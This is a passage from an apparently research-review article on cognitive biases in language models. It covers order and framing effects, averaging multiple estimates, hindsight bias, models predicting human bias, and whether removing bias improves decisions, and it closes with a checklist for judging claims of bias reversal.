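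Order also affected Jev's accuracy on the 30 scenarios about combined events, which was 40% when the combined event came first and 52% when it came second. In two scenarios, changing the order raised its accuracy from zero to 100%. These results, and the framing effect that reversed when the researchers reworded the problem, show that a single question can't establish the direction of a bias, however often the model answers it.

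### When the human explanation doesn't fit

Psychologists attribute many biases to limited attention, tiredness or the wish to protect one's self-image, and these may have no counterpart in a model. For example, GPT-4o's ratings shifted after it wrote about Putin, but this doesn't show that the model has a self-image to protect.

A model can answer correctly for an unexpected reason. Lin describes a test by Strachan and colleagues (2024) of whether people and models understand faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Llama 2 70B did better than both people and GPT-4. But when the researchers added scenarios that implied the speaker did know, the model still answered that the speaker didn't. Its fixed tendency to give this answer happened to match the correct answers in the original test.

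One way to test a human explanation is to try a remedy that depends on it. People's estimates often improve when they estimate the same quantity more than once and average the results. This works because some of the errors differ and cancel out. If n estimates are equally variable and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging multiplies the variance of the error by

(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

With five estimates, the variance falls by 80% if the errors are unrelated, but by only 8% if r is 0.9.

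Jhang asked models for five estimates in a single response, with a weight for each. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol judged how likely it was that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, both drove a lorry for a living and belonged to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for one estimate. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. The model had spread its five estimates around nearly the same answer, so averaging them changed little.

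Jhang specified 45 statistical tests in advance, some of the technique and others of the biases. Eleven confirmed an effect, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum he had set for practical importance, and it was harmful. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and then had to state its probability, asking for five estimates increased the error by 10.7 percentage points. The same request reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.2 points.

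In a follow-up, Jhang compared four ways of asking questions with calculable answers. The table shows the averages for four models, in percentage points.

| What the model had to give | Error in updating a probability | Error on framing questions | Gap between positive and negative wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| A short calculation | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
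| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Giving several estimates made models worse at updating probabilities but better at the framing questions. With weights, the improvement on framing came largely from one model, Gemma 4 26B. Doing a short calculation worked best on every measure. Averaging answers from separate conversations would match the human technique more closely, but it can't remove an error that all the answers share.

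Jhang also found a possible reversal of hindsight bias. He told models how a short scenario ended, then asked them to ignore the ending and predict from the situation alone. Four configurations gave the ending a lower probability than they had when they hadn't been told it. In Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort, the difference was about four percentage points.

The instruction to ignore the ending may have caused some overcorrection, but Flash's estimates were still about three points too low without that instruction. When Flash gave five estimates instead of one, the shift changed from −4.0 points to +0.5, so the apparent reversal depended on the answer format. Jhang had planned to test only for a shift in the human direction and treats the negative shifts as descriptive.

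### Having a bias and predicting one

A model can predict a bias in people without having that bias itself. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested whether models could make such predictions. A chatbot gave each of 1,648 people one of six decisions designed to reveal a framing effect or status quo bias, after either a simple conversation or a demanding one that involved comparisons and memorising details. The researchers then gave models each participant's demographic details and conversation, and asked them to respond as that participant.

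This produced 12 comparisons, one for each combination of decision and conversation type. A model was correct on a comparison if it showed a statistically significant bias where people did, or none where they didn't. The table shows the number correct with a prompt that told the model only that it was a participant in a study, and with one that told it to be highly susceptible to biases.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Told to be biased |
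|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 8 |

Pilli and Nallur conclude that the GPT-4 models predict people better than GPT-5. That holds for the minimal prompt, but GPT-5 did slightly better than GPT-4.1 when the researchers told both to be biased. The scores also come from only twelve comparisons. People showed a significant bias in six of them, so a model that was always biased would have scored six.

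The score does not measure the size of the bias, which GPT-4.1 often exaggerated. In a choice between two academic jobs after a simple conversation, labelling one as the current job had an effect of 0.46 in people and 2.78 in GPT-4.1, using Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two percentages. If the choices were centred on 50%, these figures would correspond to a change from 39% to 61% in people and from about 1% to 99% in the model. The researchers had minimised randomness in the model's answers, which can make a moderate preference look extreme.

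GPT-4.1 was also poor at predicting individuals' choices. Given the full conversation, it was right 76% of the time in an investment problem, but only 53% in the job problem and 48% in a choice between restaurants. Replacing the participants' replies with random text barely changed its accuracy, so it was probably predicting a typical choice instead of learning about the person.

The demanding conversations strengthened two of the three framing effects in people, which fits the theory that people rely more on intuition when their working memory is busy. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 showed a stronger effect in one of these two tasks and a weaker one in the other. GPT-5's changes tended to go in the opposite direction from people's, but with only six tasks this could be due to chance.

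A company that used these models instead of participants might therefore find the right bias but greatly overestimate its size, and a newer model wouldn't necessarily do better. Asking a model to play a participant mixes its own biases with its knowledge of people's biases. Researchers could separate the two by asking the model what it would choose, and then what percentage of people would choose each option.

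### Does removing a bias improve decisions?

In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue against removing biases wholesale for two reasons. First, biases are often useful shortcuts, though how useful depends on the situation. For example, a doctor may quote a survival rate instead of a death rate because of how the treatment compares with the alternatives, so a patient who responds to the wording isn't necessarily being foolish. Second, no correction is neutral. A self-driving car that stays on course and hits three people instead of swerving into one shows a bias towards inaction, but swerving also reflects a moral view.

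They present no data, but the claim in their title follows logically. If two versions of a question have the same best answer, a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once, but a model that repeats its answer may be wrong both times. Malberg and colleagues' random "model" had almost no bias on average, even though choosing at random is a poor way to make decisions.

In Jhang's exploratory results, two models became less biased but also less accurate when they gave five weighted estimates instead of one. For Gemma 4 26B, the gap between positive and negative wording fell from 6.9 to 5.0 percentage points, but the average error on the framing questions rose from 7.0 to 10.2. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern. The test used only three pairs of questions, each with several answer scales.

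The claim that biases are useful is less convincing for models than for people. Shortcuts save people time and effort, but a model can often do the full calculation with little computation. In Jhang's follow-up, doing so removed nearly all the error. That evidence covers only problems with a calculable answer. For open-ended decisions, a shortcut might still do better than a long chain of doubtful reasoning.

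Developers may also be able to remove a bias while keeping what makes it useful. The doctor's choice of words matters only if it carries information. In Jhang's status quo test, models responded strongly to informed advice and little, if at all, to random labels, so the two responses are separable. The argument about neutrality is strong for moral dilemmas but weak for anchoring, because no moral view implies that a random number should affect a marketing budget.

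### Checks for a claim of reversal

1. Look at the answers to an actual question. They should move against the human direction, because an error in the scoring formula can reverse the sign of every result.
2. Find out whether people answered the same or similar questions. If they didn't, the human direction is an assumption.
3. Ask whether the feature is really irrelevant. The best tests state that a number or label is random.
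4. Check what the correct score would be. Two of Jhang's configurations had reliably negative scores for combined events, but this was no reversal, since a combined event can't be more likely than either of its parts.
5. Count the questions, not the answers.
6. Look for newly written questions, different wordings and every order of the options.
7. Make sure that the model can do the task. Its answers to a similar question without the biasing feature should be sensible.
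8. Consider the size of the effect in its original units, such as dollars or percentage points.
9. See whether other models show the reversal, and whether it appears outside the test. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) recommends comparing test scores with behaviour in realistic tasks. For the disposition effect, researchers could let a model manage a simulated portfolio for several months and record which shares it sells.
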